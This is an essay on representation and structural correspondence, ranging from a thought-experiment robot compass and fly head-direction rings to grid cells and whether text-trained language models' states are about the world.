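The shifted ring in the last row of the table makes every turn correctly because shifting all the units leaves the relations among them unchanged. The robot's success therefore depends on those relations, not on which unit stands for east. A fly's internal compass has an arbitrary shift of this kind. In the shifted ring, unit 5 goes high when the robot faces east because a wire leads to it from sensor 3. That wire is a causal connection, which an account based on structure alone was not supposed to need.

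Lyre lists causal grounding as a condition separate from use, and credits Isaac with the phrase "causally grounded homomorphisms". In practice, the two conditions are hard to separate, because using a structure takes causal connections. The robot needs something to make the right unit go high at the right time, a circuit that responds to distances round the ring, and wheels that carry out the result.

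But a connection through the senses is only one way to provide the last of them. Suppose someone cuts all eight sensor wires while unit 1 is high and the robot faces north. If the wheel counter keeps moving the activity round the ring, the robot can still make its turns, and its success still depends on a match between units and headings. The robot would do just as well if unit 1 had gone high by luck. Its own movements now connect the ring to the headings.

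Movement also helps to choose between headings and hours. If the robot turned one step clockwise each time the hour changed, its ring would match both the clock and the headings. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the general danger that a system's states may match one structure only because that structure matches another, and the second may be the one that explains what the system does. To find out which structure explains the robot's success, one could turn the robot by hand in the middle of an hour, or stop the clock. If the robot can still find the charging point after either change, its success depends on its heading, because only the heading determines how far it has to turn.

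Exploiting a structural correspondence therefore includes causal connection. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to derive content from resemblance alone, but less of a problem for Shea, who combines structure with causes and task functions (the outcomes that the system has been shaped to achieve).

### Structure first, with a tether

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman also combines structure with causal links, but he reverses Harnad's order. Harnad begins with names connected to the senses and builds descriptions from them. Sloman thinks that most of a concept's meaning comes from its place in a theory, and that sensing and acting only *tether* the theory to a particular part of the world. He prefers this word to "grounding", which suggests that meaning has to come from sensory experience.

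Sloman borrows the idea from logic. A set of axioms limits what its symbols can stand for, because only some collections of things, known as its *models*, make all the axioms true. Adding an axiom usually excludes some models. Observations and experiments exclude more, although a few alternatives may always remain. The strongest evidence comes from science. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle now called the neutrino in 1930, and physicists discussed its charge, spin and energy with no way of picking one out until it was detected in 1956. Harnad could reply that "neutrino" got its grounding from the words in its description, as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". But words such as "charge" and "spin" also get much of their meaning from physical theory, so it is hard to trace the description back to words that simply name things we can sense.

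Rich structures also tend to need fewer anchors than simple ones. In Lyre's example, three points that are all the same distance apart can be matched with another such triangle in six ways, because the distances don't distinguish them. If the distances are 3, 4 and 5 metres, each point has its own pair of distances and only one match is possible. A structure as complicated as a person's whole picture of the world may have no symmetries, which would leave only one way to match its parts to items once its domain and relations are settled.

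That condition is where Newman's objection applies to Sloman. If a theory's relations can be anything, adding axioms cannot confine it to one domain, because any large enough collection will provide a model. So at least some tethers must attach to relations, not just to individual items. The robot has both kinds: a wire connects unit 3 with facing east, and the wheel counter connects "one place along the ring" with a 45-degree turn. Given these two links, the structure determines what the other seven units stand for. Sloman is right that structure can settle most of the details, as the 12.3 bits suggest. But those bits measure a choice among pairings of units with headings, and without the tethers there would be no reason to consider headings at all.

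### Structural representations and detectors

Many philosophers became interested in structural representation because they thought it could separate real representations from mere *detectors*, states that a particular stimulus triggers and that then trigger a response. According to Gładziejewski, Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain what job it does as one. Ramsey thinks detectors fail this "job description challenge" because they only pass an effect along, as other links in a causal chain do. A map seems different, since its user relies on it to stand in for the terrain.

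Alex Morgan replied in 2014 that detectors are structural representations too, and Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro (2020) and Marco Facchin (2021) have made similar arguments. Artiga illustrates the claim with a night-flying cricket that listens for the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in its ear fires 50 times faster when "on" than when "off", and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation between the cell's two states then corresponds to the relation between the two sounds. The cricket escapes bats because the cell is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, so it seems to exploit the correspondence.

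Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by exploitation. The cricket uses each state of the cell, but not the relation between them. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster when "on" than when "off", instead of 50 times, and the cell still switched on at the right times, the cricket would escape just as often. The cricket therefore fails the test that the robot passed by counting places. Artiga makes the same argument about a light receptor with many levels of activity. Rearranging the levels would make no difference, as long as each still went with its own brightness and had the same effect as before.

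But simple mechanisms can pass the test. Bees learn to associate a colour with nectar. In a field of sunflowers, a strong link between a bee's states for yellow and for nectar corresponds to a lasting link between the colour and the food. Artiga imagines a garden where a child has painted all the flowers pink. Bees that learn there to connect pink with nectar will do badly once the paint has gone, because the link in their brains has no lasting counterpart outside them. A bee's success therefore depends on whether the relation between its states matches a relation in the world, but the mechanism may be just two connected detectors.

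Shea's second condition probably excludes the bees, because nothing in a bee needs to respond to the strength of the link. But it admits some fairly basic processes in perception. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different cells respond to the colours and the shapes. According to one theory, the brain uses timing to track which colour belongs to which shape. The cells for "yellow" and "circle" fire in step, and further cells respond when their inputs arrive together. Firing in step is then a relation between vehicles that stands for a relation between properties, and the further cells are sensitive to it. But this relation can only indicate that two properties belong to the same object.

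Some animals seem to make richer use of relations. An insect that has found food near a landmark can store a snapshot of the view and later move to reduce the difference between the snapshot and its current view. The difference serves as a measure of how far it still has to go. Models of how bees compute this difference involve operations such as subtracting and averaging directions.

Artiga then argues that if exploitation is a weak requirement, structural representations include detectors or simple combinations of them. If philosophers strengthen it by requiring rich computation, or use while the object is absent, the remaining cases may look like clear representations because of these additions rather than their structure. Representations can typically stand for something absent, whether or not structure is involved. The added features also don't reliably occur together. For example, a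 daily body clock can keep time for several days without light, although it may be no more than a detector of the time of day.

This is a good argument against treating structural representation as a special kind that better deserves to be called representation. It is a weaker argument against using structure to explain content, a question Artiga leaves aside. The search for a special kind may have been a mistake, as the robot example suggests. The robot's two steering circuits can share one ring, so whether the ring works as a set of detectors or as a map depends on which circuit reads it. A circuit might also use only a few of the relations among the units, which would put the ring somewhere in between.

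### Inverted colours

In 1690 John Locke considered whether a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would call violets "violet" and marigolds "yellow", so nobody would notice. Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum*. Whether it is possible depends on how far the structure of colour experience fixes what each experience is like. The visitor faced a similar question about units and headings.

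Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, treats it as a problem about labels. He calls an aspect of experience *non-collatable* if there is no reasonable way to establish that two people share it. Colour experiences are his main example. When two people look at a clear sky, they can check that the same light reaches their eyes and that they both say "blue", but this does not tell them whether their experiences are alike. But people can compare relations among their experiences, for instance by agreeing that orange is more like red than like green.

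If people could label their experiences without regard to these relations, there would be 40,320 ways to label eight hues, just as there were for eight headings. If the labels have to respect the relations, people can rearrange them only by an *automorphism*, a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations. A circle of eight evenly spaced hues has 16 automorphisms. One person's experiences could therefore be rotated or reversed relative to another's, and both people would still judge the same hues similar.

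An irregular set of colours has fewer automorphisms. Suppose red can be more vivid than any of the other seven hues. Every automorphism must then leave red where it is, so only two remain, one that changes nothing and one that reverses the circle around red. If yellow, two places away, is also lighter than all the others, only the automorphism that changes nothing remains. Irregularities like these fix which colour is which, as anchors do, but they are part of the structure itself.

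Lyre argues that human colour experience is irregular in this way. People can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and red can be more saturated than yellow. A person whose experiences of red and yellow had been swapped would judge similarities differently, and a careful experiment could reveal the difference. Kleiner leaves the question to measurement, but he accepts that some sequences of colour experiences may have only one possible labelling. Researchers could then study them like anything else that people can compare.

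Lyre admits that another species might have perfectly symmetrical colours, but replies that even these would have connections with the other senses. Dark surfaces get hotter in the sun than light ones, so a creature that saw dark as light would find a mismatch between sight and touch. This example works better for lightness than for hue, since it is hard to think of an effect that red surfaces have on the skin and green ones do not. A creature with inverted experiences from birth might also learn the opposite association.

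On Lyre's view, an experience is nothing more than a place in a structure, so a change to one part of the structure can affect all the rest. He accepts that people with red-green colour blindness experience every colour differently from other people, including blue. He also thinks that as people lose the ability to hear the highest notes, lower ones come to sound very high to them, and that they rarely notice because all their experiences of pitch shift together.

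Asymmetry rules out rearrangements within a single set of qualities, but not a person whose experiences have the same irregular pattern but entirely different qualities. Similarly, an irregular ring of units could match either an irregular clock or an irregular set of headings. Lyre concedes that no argument from structure can exclude such a person, though he regards the possibility as a philosopher's fantasy. We can find out whether the robot's ring stands for headings or hours by tracing its wires and seeing which tasks it helps with. But if Kleiner is right that colour experiences are non-collatable, no such investigation could compare the qualities themselves.

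## Compasses and maps in animal brains

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a ring of tissue near the centre of its brain, the *ellipsoid body*, that works much like the robot's ring. Each compass neuron, or E-PG neuron, receives signals in one wedge of it. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found that activity in these neurons moves round the ring as the fly turns.

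### One bump on a ring

Seelig and Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope and let the fly walk on a ball floating on air. A curved screen around the fly showed a vertical stripe. When the fly turned the ball, a computer moved the stripe as though the fly had turned in front of it. The compass neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and the microscope recorded the glow in 16 wedges of the ring.

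At any moment, a stretch of about 82 degrees of the ring was active. This *bump* of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. To calculate the bump's position, the researchers gave each wedge an arrow pointing outwards from the centre of the ring, whose length reflected the wedge's activity, and added the arrows together. In 15 flies, the direction of the combined arrow closely followed the fly's direction relative to the stripe, apart from a difference that was constant for each fly but varied between flies.

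When the researchers displayed a scene with several features, they still found a single bump of about the same width. This suggests that the bump was not just an image of what the fly saw, since an image of that scene should have been wider or more complicated. Two identical stripes also produced only one bump. When the stripe suddenly jumped to a new place, the bump followed, though sometimes slowly. The researchers also changed how far the scene moved for each turn of the ball, and the bump nearly always followed the scene rather than the fly's own movements.

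In complete darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, but it missed very small or slow ones and gradually drifted away from the true heading. The robot's ring would drift in the same way if it relied on its wheel counter. When a fly stood still in the dark, the ring received no cues from sight or movement, yet it sometimes kept the fly's last heading for more than 30 seconds. Even if the glow had faded, the bump reappeared in the expected wedges when the fly started walking again.

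### What holds the bump and what moves it

In the 1990s, theorists had proposed a kind of circuit that would behave like this, a *ring attractor*. In a simple version, the activity *r*<sub>i</sub> of neuron *i* changes according to

τ d*r*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*r*<sub>i</sub> + [Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*(*i* − *j*) *r*<sub>j</sub> + *b*]<sub>+</sub>.

Here τ sets how quickly the neurons respond, *b* is a steady input that all of them receive, and the brackets with a plus sign replace any negative total with zero. The weight *w* is positive between neurons close together on the ring and negative between the rest. Neighbours therefore keep one another active after a stimulus has gone, while inhibition stops the bump from spreading and suppresses any second bump. Since *w* depends only on how far apart two neurons are, a bump that is stable in one position is equally stable in every other. The circuit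 can therefore hold any heading, and no position on the ring is fixed as north.

*Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) distinguishes this stabilizing circuit from a second one that shifts the bump. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, traced the shifting circuit to cells called P-EN neurons. It works as follows:

1. The compass neurons send signals to another structure, the protocerebral bridge, where the bump appears twice, once on the left and once on the right.
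2. P-EN neurons pick up each copy and send it back to the ring, slightly displaced. Those on the left side send it to a place just clockwise of the original bump, and those on the right to a place just anticlockwise of it.
3. When the fly turns right, the P-EN neurons on the right fire more and those on the left fire less.
4. The ring now receives more excitation on the anticlockwise side of the bump, so the bump moves that way. A left turn moves it clockwise.

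The bump moves in the opposite direction to the fly, just as the lamplight moves anticlockwise round the robot's rim when the robot turns clockwise. Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from individual P-EN neurons and found the expected preference for one direction of turning. On average, the cells fired 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. When the researchers blocked the P-EN neurons' output, activity in the compass neurons changed. The fly therefore has both an equivariant encoding (one whose states change in step with the world) and a mechanism that carries out the internal counterpart of a turn.

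Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested the stabilizing circuit by creating bumps in flies whose compass neurons could be activated with a laser. When they stimulated one part of the ring, a new bump formed there and the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. When they stimulated two places at once, they could always suppress the first bump by raising the laser power at the second, as one would expect if the neurons inhibit one another.

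A simpler circuit, in which the most active neurons silence all the others, would also allow only one bump. But the order of the neurons would not matter in that circuit, so a bump left alone in the dark should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The artificial bumps instead drifted to neighbouring places. Which neurons are next to each other therefore makes a physical difference in the fly's ring, and is not just a result of how people draw it.

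### How a fly's ring gets its anchor

The bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly when the stripe is in front of it, and in another fly when the stripe is behind it. Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019) found in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* that this offset also differs between scenes for a single fly. The visitor who tried to match the robot's units to headings would have the same problem with a fly.

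Visual signals reach the compass neurons through *ring neurons*, each of which responds to objects in a particular part of the fly's view and inhibits compass neurons. Each ring neuron has a branch that runs around the ellipsoid body and overlaps every compass neuron, so the anatomy allows any pairing of view and heading. In *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019) measured the voltage in 73 compass neurons while flashing a bright bar at random positions. The bar inhibited almost every neuron at some positions and not at others. But across flies, a neuron's place in the ring did not predict which bar positions inhibited it.

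Both 2019 papers propose that experience sets the offset. If the connection from a ring neuron to a compass neuron weakens whenever both are active together, then when the stripe returns to an earlier position, it will least inhibit the compass neurons that were active last time, and the bump will settle there. Each turn the fly makes then reinforces whatever offset it started with.

Kim and colleagues tested this by giving flies a new offset. They used a laser to hold the bump at a chosen angle to a scene, and moved the bump and the scene together through eight positions. After five minutes, they turned the laser off and let the fly control the scene. The bump now followed the scene with the new offset. The procedure had no such effect in darkness, or in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

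The researchers then trained flies on only part of the ring. When the bump covered 180 degrees during training, 6 of 10 flies still acquired the new offset around the whole ring. When it covered 60 degrees, 7 of 20 did. In those flies, vision had anchored a few positions directly, and the circuit's own order and turning signals could extend the pairing to the rest. A purely causal account can describe each wedge's new connection with the scene, but it doesn't explain why wedges that took no part in the training also changed. A purely structural account doesn't capture the change in offset, because every relation on the ring stays the same.

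Fisher and colleagues changed the offset without stimulating the compass neurons. They trained flies by having them walk for 20 minutes in a scene with two identical landmarks on opposite sides, so the view repeated every half turn. During a full turn, the bump often went over one half of the ring twice and skipped the other half, so opposite headings shared a position, as in the second of the four-unit robots. When one landmark was removed, the old offset returned in about half the experiments. In the others, the offset changed or kept switching between two values. In separate recordings, the visual input to a compass neuron changed most if the neuron's activity had varied strongly with heading during the training, and seeing the two landmarks was not enough on its own to change it.

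After Kim and colleagues paired the visual scene and the bump so that they moved in conflicting directions, the scene drove the bump backwards around the ring. In their computer model, the fly's turning signals eventually corrected this, but the trials with real flies were too short to show whether the same would happen. The turning signals therefore seem to determine which direction around the ring corresponds to a clockwise turn, which neither the ring's order nor a single visual anchor can do.

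Young zebrafish, like flies, have to learn how landmarks pair with heading. Tanaka and Portugues found that the pairing differs between individuals and depends on experience.

Experiments have not fully settled what the bump represents. All the flies in these experiments had their heads fixed, so the bump could represent the direction of the head or of the body. Seelig and Jayaraman's method was also too slow to show whether it represents the direction the fly is facing or the one it is about to face. On Kim and colleagues' model, the bump may instead track the angle to an object without correcting for the fly's change of place. If the fly moves 1 metre east, the direction of an object that was 1 metre north of it changes by 45 degrees, while the direction of an object that was 100 metres north changes by only about 0.6 degrees. A compass that relies on the distant object therefore gives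 almost the same result whether it represents the fly's heading or the angle to the object. Fisher and colleagues think that the visual neurons they studied are well suited to detecting the Sun, which is so far away that the fly's movements have almost no effect on its direction. This makes it hard to tell, in a fly's normal life, whether the bump represents heading or the angle to the Sun.

### Landmarks and maps in mammals

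Rats and mice have *head-direction cells*, each of which fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Fisher and colleagues note that when an experimenter moves a visual landmark around the animal, the preferred directions of all these cells rotate together. The cells may form a ring attractor like the fly's, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) points out that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections among them.

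Landmarks also influence where hippocampal *place cells* fire. In 1987, Robert Muller and John Kubie recorded from these cells while rats foraged in a plain cylinder with a white card on the wall. When they moved the card around the wall between sessions, the places where the cells fired rotated with it. James Knierim and colleagues reported in 1995 that such a card had much less influence if the experimenters had always disoriented the rats before putting them in the cylinder. Those rats had little chance to learn that the card stayed in place relative to their own sense of direction. As in the fly, a landmark seems to gain its influence when its position is consistent with the animal's movements.

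Place cells are not arranged in the tissue the way their places are arranged in the world, so a map made of them must depend on some other relation. Williams describes one candidate, the strength of the connections between cells. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections and to be active together, so how strongly two cells are connected can correspond to how close their places are.

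An animal that tracks its position from its own movements needs a *gain*, a factor that converts movement into distance on the map. In *Recalibration of path integration in hippocampal place cells*, Jayakumar, Madhav and colleagues (2019) let rats run round a circular track while projected landmarks moved in proportion to the rats' own movement. If a metre of running always looks like more than a metre, the mismatch between landmarks and movement grows with every step. The place cells' gain shifted towards what the rats saw, and the change persisted after the landmarks disappeared. *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* (2025) describes a similar conflict, with simultaneous recordings from place cells and head-direction cells. Both gains changed by the same amount while the rats ran forwards, but the head-direction cells kept their old gain while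 the rats stood still and moved their heads. Landmarks therefore correct the map's starting point and also adjust how far a given movement shifts the animal's position on the map.

### The torus in grid cells

*Grid cells*, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. They come in groups, or *modules*, and the cells in a module have the same spacing between their firing places. Along a single line, a module with a spacing of 50 centimetres is in the same state at 10, 60 and 110 centimetres. Its state depends on

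*x* mod λ,

the remainder when the position *x* is divided by the spacing λ. Moving 15 centimetres takes both 10 and 60 to positions that again share a state, 25 and 75. The module can therefore be updated from movement alone, although it can't distinguish places one spacing apart. A second module with a spacing of 30 centimetres can tell 10 from 60, and the two together repeat only every 150 centimetres.

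On a floor, the pattern repeats in two directions. Joining the opposite edges of one repeating tile makes a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. The joint activity of a module should therefore have the shape of a torus. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for this shape in three rats, using probes that recorded from hundreds of cells at once, in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022). They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each.

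At each moment, the firing rates of a module's cells define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Gardner and colleagues reduced these spaces to six dimensions and looked for holes in the resulting clouds of points. They did this by expanding a ball around every point. Small gaps soon closed, but holes in the overall shape lasted much longer. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The clouds from all six modules had these features when the rats foraged in an open box, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with shuffled timing.

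The torus remained when the rats ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the grid pattern on the floor. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep, and in four during slow-wave sleep. Individual cells largely kept their places on the torus. Between the box and the track, a cell's place shifted by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data.

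This is good evidence that connections within the brain maintain the structure, since a sleeping rat receives almost no information about its surroundings. But the relations among brain cells may also reflect rhythms in their activity. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) argues that such rhythms play a key role in making the torus appear in recordings.

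The torus also has an offset, which is its alignment with the environment. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports that the torus stayed intact in mice running along a virtual track, while its alignment with the track shifted. During sleep, it may not align with any place. The same internal structure can therefore be present whether or not a particular state represents the animal's location.

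### Running through places the animal is not in

When a rat pauses, some of its place cells fire in the same order as on an earlier run. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* describes this *replay* as compressing an experience into roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers first observed it in sleep, but it also occurs while rats are awake. Williams cites several models in which replay helps an animal plan. In these models, the place cells are active without input from the current surroundings, and the connections between them are used to find a short route to a goal.

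In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster looked for such routes in rats' brain activity before the rats set out. The rats searched for chocolate milk in an arena 2 metres square with 36 small wells. On every other trial, the milk was in a "home" well that stayed the same all day. On the remaining trials, its location was unpredictable. Before a rat ran home, its place cells often fired in a sequence leading from its current position towards the home well. These sequences predicted the path it was about to take, even when it had not previously run to that goal from that starting point. No sense organ was responding to the places along the path in that order, so the activity looks like the use of a map.

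A sequence can predict a choice without causing it, however. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted activity in the hippocampus of rats learning a three-armed maze. They did this during *sharp-wave ripples*, the brief bursts in which most replay occurs. The rats did worse when the correct arm depended on where they had just been, but could still learn to return to the central arm. In 2019, Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues found that artificially lengthening ripples improved rats' memory in a maze. These experiments show that ripples affect how well rats perform in mazes. But neither experiment replaced a sequence leading to one place with a sequence leading to another, so they do not show that the replayed route determines the route the rat takes.

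Other results count against a simple planning account. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported that replay in their maze reflected past experiences, including places where rats had previously found reward, rather than the rats' next choice. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) examined sequences representing places ahead of a moving rat. These sequences extended further ahead as rats learned where the reward was, on both correct and mistaken trials. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a functional hippocampus.

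In 2025, Caitlin Mallory, John Widloski and Foster suggested that some sequences that seem to show a rat's future path may not be plans. For about three seconds after a rat stopped, replay avoided the path the rat had just taken. Their model produced the same pattern because neurons that had recently fired were less likely to fire again. Rats often leave by a different path from the one they arrived on, so replay that only avoids the previous path could look like planning. This doesn't easily account for sequences that lead to one particular well, but it makes a match between replay and the rat's next path weaker evidence of planning than it first appeared.

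### Whether a compass needs content

Sceptics see no need to say that any of these states represent anything. They can say that past inputs put the compass neurons into a certain state, which helps steer the fly much as the pressure in a valve helps control an engine. On this view, the interpretation "the bump means north" comes from the researchers, who add up the arrows and correct for each fly's offset before comparing the result with its heading. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto argue that a brain can exploit even a structural similarity without any of its states having content.

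The 2017 experiments gave the sceptics some support. Kim and colleagues moved the bump without greatly changing the fly's behaviour, and when tethered flies flew in the dark, the bump seldom followed their turns. Tethering may explain the second result, because it prevents the organs that sense rotation in flight from working normally. The first result matters more, because the fly is not using the bump as a map if moving it makes no difference to behaviour.

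In 2019, Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues studied flies walking in a straight line at a chosen angle to a bright object. When the researchers shifted the bump, the flies slowed and turned in the direction that would return it to its original position. The flies seemed to be comparing the bump with a stored goal, as the improved robot compares the active unit with a remembered one. If the goal is stored on the same ring, this comparison works with any offset. Moving the bump may have had so little effect in the 2017 experiments because those flies were not trying to keep to a course.

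A description in terms of inputs also leaves out what different histories have in common. Turning left by 90 degrees and turning right by 270 degrees produce different sequences of signals, but both leave the fly with the same heading, and a well-calibrated ring ends up in the same state after either. If the bump then drifts by 40 degrees in the dark and the fly walks 40 degrees off course, the mismatch between bump and heading explains both the error and its size.

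Hutto could accept this explanation and still deny that the bump has content. He and Erik Myin hold that states with conditions of truth or accuracy arise only with shared practices such as language. But someone who agrees that the bump can match or fail to match the fly's heading, and that this explains why the fly succeeds or fails, has accepted nearly everything Shea means by content. The remaining disagreement is whether accuracy requires more, and further recordings from flies are unlikely to settle it.

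There is similar evidence for place cells. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues trained mice to lick for a reward at one location on a virtual track. When the researchers activated a small number of the place cells for that location while the mice were elsewhere, the mice tended to lick there too, as one would expect if the cells' activity represented the reward location and the mice were acting on a mistake. It is harder to defend replay against the sceptic. Replay sequences correspond to routes through places the animal is not in. But until an experiment shows that changing the replayed route changes the animal's choice, the sequences might only store old routes, without helping the animal choose a new one.

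## Language models trained on text

A large language model is a neural network that calculates, for a given piece of text, how likely each possible next *token* is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding tokens. These activation vectors are the candidate vehicles. If developers train the network on text alone, it has nothing like the wire from the robot's sensor 3, and lamps and coconuts affect it only through what people have written.

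Few leading systems are still limited to text. Many also take images and use tools such as search engines, and some control robots. The text-only model is now a limiting case, but it is useful for studying what other sources of representation, such as structural correspondence, can do without the senses.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against such models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to most messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

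The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. The octopus has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one. Later a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be no help, because they think it has learned only which signals follow which and that nobody can learn meaning from that.

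The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models perform. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, probably because their training text covers far more than two people's messages. But Bender and Koller's main claim was about meaning. Although an octopus that had tapped every cable in the world might give excellent advice, one could still ask what made any of its internal states about bears.

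Williams points out that the octopus story is most persuasive if only causal or informational links can give a state its content. Even then, one could suggest that the octopus's states correlate with coconuts indirectly, through the word "coconut". But the word correlates only weakly with coconuts, because people also talk about things that are absent, long gone or fictional. The octopus's states cannot carry more information about the coconuts on A's island than the telegrams do.

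### Borrowed contact with the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only model can have states that are about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They rely on two conditions from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

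For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the general patterns of language rather than to single messages. People wrote the text, and their dealings with the world affected what they wrote. The model's link to the world runs through other people, as do the links behind most of what anyone believes about quarks or ancient cities. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a similar account, in which people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations.

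The second condition is harder to meet. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In *pre-training*, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers often have people compare the network's answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, then train it to give the preferred kinds of answer more often. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a state survives fine-tuning because it helps the network give accurate answers, its function depends on how the world is.

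They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough, especially where strict rules govern the text. Their evidence includes networks trained only on lists of moves from board games. Researchers could read the position of the pieces in Othello from a network's activity, and when they altered the state for one square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that the network seems to use a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method. This gives reason to doubt that it has a unified model of the game, though its states could still track individual squares. But text about most subjects, such as the location of the nearest coconut, doesn't determine the facts the way a list of Othello moves determines where every piece is.

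If this account is right, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training favoured states that track something beyond them. Connecting a language model to a separately controlled robot doesn't change what the model's own states are about. In an earlier version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict these recordings would tie the word "football" to the look and feel of the game, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world. In some recent robot systems, by contrast, developers train perception and action together, so training can preserve a state because it helps the robot bring about a result.

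Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to both steps of the argument. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from February 2026.) His first objection is that the model's history of selection depends on people's contact with the world, not its own. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal whose states acquire content also suffers when they are wrong. A language model does not suffer such consequences when its states are wrong. A human rater, who does live in the world, judges its text, and the model receives only a score.

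The objection identifies a real difference, but it is less clear that the difference matters. In the factory, a machine scrapped the robots that missed the hatches, and the robots' steering did not depend on their wanting to survive. A sheepdog's skills likewise owe much to breeders, who had their own reasons for preferring some dogs to others. The remaining difference is that the dog perceives sheep and the robot detects light from the lamp, while the model receives only text.

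Cojocariu's second objection is that a trained model's states follow the text and not the things it describes. A frog's detector stops firing if someone removes the fly, but if fires stopped burning tomorrow, the model's states for "fire" would stay the same. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth, which he calls "a map of Earth carried to Mars". The settlers soon use "outside" differently because there is no air to breathe there, but the model still recommends a walk outside for some fresh air.

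The comparison supports the other side more than he intends. A settler who uses a map of Earth on Mars has applied it to the wrong planet, but the map is still about Earth. Human beliefs also often fail to keep up with changes. Someone who spends a winter at a polar station may still believe that a minister is in office after she has resigned, and the belief is false because it is still about her.

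Cojocariu could answer that this person has other states that respond directly to the world, and that beliefs about distant ministers are built on them, much as Harnad's "zebra" is built on "horse" and "stripes". A text-only model has no such states. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case. The disagreement is therefore over whether a system needs its own direct links to the world or can rely on other people's. Examples about quarks cannot settle this, because everyone who thinks about quarks has also seen and touched things.

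A parallel dispute concerns whether the words that models produce refer to anything. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, a person can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to its bearer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community of speakers. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp replies that mechanical repetition may be enough, while Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that models pass on meaning from the texts people wrote. Even if these arguments are right about words, they don't show that a model's activation vectors represent anything, since a photocopier also produces words that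 refer and nobody concludes that its internal states are about anything.

### Colours, places and days

The structural approach starts with relations among the model's states. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained on text, including BERT. They compared the resulting vectors with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. Colours that look alike tended to have similar vectors. The match was modest but statistically significant, and better for warm colours than cool ones.

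Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported a similar result for places and dates in 2023. They gave existing models the names of cities, landmarks, historical figures and so on, and recorded the activation vector *h* for each name. They then fitted a formula such as

latitude = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A formula of this kind is called a linear *probe*. It gave fairly accurate positions for places that they had not used to fit it. But when they left out every place in a country and then applied the probe to that country, it tended to get the direction from other places right and the absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the model had learned the layout, while the probe had memorized how to convert it into latitude and longitude. The probe's training data would then have supplied the anchors.

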